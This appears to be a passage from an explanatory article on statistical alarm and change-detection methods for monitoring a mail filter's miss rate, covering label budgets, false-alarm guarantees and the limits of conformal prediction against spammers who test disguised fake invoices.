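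The simpler alarm, which goes off at five misses in a weekly audit, responds faster than the betting method, but its low false alarm rate depends on the miss rate normally staying at 0.2%. If the miss rate rose to 0.5%, which is still acceptable, the alarm would go off in about 11% of weeks. The betting method's guarantee holds at any miss rate up to 0.5%. An attack that adds only 200 disguised messages a day would leave the miss rate below that limit, so the monitor isn't designed to detect it.

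### How much unlabelled mail can speed up an alarm

Only the false alarm guarantee holds for arbitrary data. Cao's results on detection speed assume that the data follow one fixed pattern before the change and another after it. Under that assumption, Cao proves that if a harmful change also shifts the unlabelled inputs by a fixed amount, a monitor that responds to the shift by requesting labels can detect the change at least about 1/b items sooner, where b is the share of items labelled in normal times. That saving is the twenty-minute wait for the next label, which a monitor relying only on earlier labels can't avoid.

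If the inputs stay the same, no method of choosing labels can avoid that wait, even one that examines every input. The disguised mail comes close to this case.

The budget in these theorems applies only before the change, so a monitor may label everything once it detects signs of a problem. The mail operator could then collect 750 labels from about eleven minutes of mail, so saving twenty minutes would matter. At a fixed 71 labels a day, collecting them would take ten days, and saving twenty minutes would be negligible. The operator most needs reviewers who can be called in at short notice.

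Cao also shows that the average time between false alarms is a poor guarantee. Suppose a monitor decides at random at the start either to label every item, with probability b, or to raise an alarm immediately. It stays within its average label budget, and a few very long runs can make its average time to a false alarm very long, even though almost every run starts with a false alarm. An operator should therefore ask for a limit on the probability of a false alarm by a given date.

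### The next message

Ordinary conformal prediction gives a guarantee for each new item, but Principato and Stoltz explain that this guarantee requires the old and new items to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. With arbitrary data, the guarantee covers only the average over many items.

Spammers break exchangeability when they choose a message because it got past the filter in a test. No threshold rule can restore the guarantee for that message. To stop a well-disguised fake invoice with 95% probability, the filter would have to stop genuine invoices of the same kind 95% of the time, or pass them to someone who can check information the filter lacks, such as whether the supplier has changed its bank account.
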